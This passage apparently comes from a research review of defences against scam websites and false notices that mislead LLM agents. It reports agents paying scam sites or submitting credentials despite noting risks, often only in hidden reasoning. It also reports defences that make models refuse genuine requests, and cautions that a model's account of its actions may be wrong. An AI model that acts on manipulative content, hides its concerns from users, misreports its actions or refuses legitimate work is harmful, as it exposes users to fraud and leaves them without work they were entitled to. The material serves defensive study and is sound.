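When the rating came first, training cut harmful actions by 70 points on Llama and 83 on Gemma, compared with the controls. Llama lost 2.9 points on genuine requests and Gemma lost 15.4, so the defence breaks even for Llama when about 4% of notices are false, and for Gemma when about 16% are. Both break-even rates are far better than the forewarning's.

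Much of that protection disappeared without the rating question, although the training examples never included one. The reduction shrank to 27 points on Llama and 55 on Gemma. Llama's three training runs also differed so much that the true effect could be anything from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Gemma's loss on genuine requests fell too, from 15.4 points to half a point. The rating question seems to make the trained model more willing to refuse requests in general, including genuine ones.

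When the trained models also read a prebunk, harmful actions fell further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but so did genuine actions, to 76.0% and 71.6%. The training and test sets use the same four tools, so these results don't show how the defence would work with an unfamiliar tool.

### The same gap on scam websites

Newer models have the same weakness when they browse. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, and gave six recent models ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The models completed nearly all the legitimate tasks. But GPT-5.6 Luna also took the harmful final step, usually a payment, on 11% of the scam sites, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 35%, the highest rate.

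When Wu and colleagues instead asked whether each site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The question invites suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the models had noticed the fraud while working on the task. The task records are better evidence. In 220 of the 492 cases of deception (45%), the model mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One model noted that a site was charging 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid it. In 164 of those 220 cases, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so someone reading only its visible messages would have missed it.

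The models that went ahead despite a concern usually gave the user's request as the reason. This matches the effect of direct requests on the false notices. Other models treated the same request as a limit, reasoning that the user hadn't agreed to the site's extra terms.

A one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams lowered deception by 24 points on the three models tested and lowered completion of legitimate tasks by only 3 points. That is a much better tradeoff than Gemini's on the false notices, perhaps because the scam sites showed visible signs of fraud. Telling the models that the payments were real changed deception by one point. Two models had explicit permission to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 attempts.

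In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) sent four models from 2025 to 91 invented scam sites with a user's card number, password and social security number. Without guidance, the models submitted such data in 72.7% of sessions. An instruction to stop and reflect before each submission lowered this to 49.4%. With that instruction, the models still submitted the data in 35.9% of the sessions where they had called the site suspicious. The newer models in *ScamWorld* handed over login, card or wallet details on only 2% of the sites that tried to collect them, so recent models have apparently learned to protect credentials better than money.

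Roy and colleagues report no leaks on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information. This result is little help in judging how often caution stops models from completing legitimate tasks. If a leak means that data reached an attacker, no leak was possible on these sites. If it means that a model submitted the data at all, the models failed every legitimate task.

A second copy of a model can check each action before it happens, which makes use of the model's better judgement. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 328 risky situations with models of that time. GPT-4o acted safely in 9.1% of them, in 53.6% with safety instructions and in 72.3% with the checker. Its helpfulness, scored from 0 to 3, was 0.65 at first, 1.18 with safety instructions and 1.15 with the checker. The same models had recognised over 98% of the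 risks when asked about them in general terms, but the right answer to every one of those questions was "risky", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies models in simple grid worlds described in text. It concludes that some failures occur when a model has the information it needs but doesn't turn it into the right action. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its action followed the replacement.

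### A check for any defence

These results suggest a test that a developer can run on any of the methods, from prompting to training. For the Norvane invoice, the test would pair the false notice about the bank account with a genuine notice of the same length and style about the invoice's due date.

1. Collect pairs like this one, including some about subjects the model knows nothing about. With 200 pairs, a rate near 50% is accurate to about 7 points either way. With 50 pairs, it is accurate to about 14.
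2. In separate, fresh conversations, ask the model to rate each item, to answer a question that depends on it (which account does Norvane use?), and to carry out the action. Separate conversations keep the rating from changing the other two results.
3. Take the action from the software's log of tool calls. A model's own account of what it did may be wrong.
4. Repeat everything without the defence, and with neutral text of the same length in its place.
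5. If the finished system will ask for a rating before acting, run the action test that way as well.

Answers need to be recorded separately from ratings because the two don't always change together. In the small study of 20 claims, Gemma-2-27B gave advice based on the false claim in 8 replies instead of 14 after reading a prebunk, although its average rating of those claims rose slightly, from 3.95 to 4.05. Reliability labels can also have little effect on answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source described as right 20% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model adopted 1.3% of them with the 20% label and 58.6% with the 90% label. The rates were 7.4% and 9.6% for a GPT model, and 27.3% and 25.9% for a Qwen model.

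The combination of results points to the fault.

| Rating | Answer | Action | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower for false items | Rejects false items | Acts on both | The model's judgement doesn't control its tools |
| Lower for false items | Repeats both | Acts on both | The model uses its judgement only when asked for it |
| Same for both | Repeats both | Acts on both | The model can't tell the items apart |
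| Low for both | Rejects both | Refuses both | The defence has made the model suspicious of everything |

A model in the third row needs better evidence, such as the publisher's name or a way to check the claim, and a stronger warning would only move it to the fourth row. A model in the first row already judges correctly, and the developer can use software to block a payment or submission until the user confirms it. The confirmation should show the model's concern, since most concerns in *ScamWorld* never reached the user.
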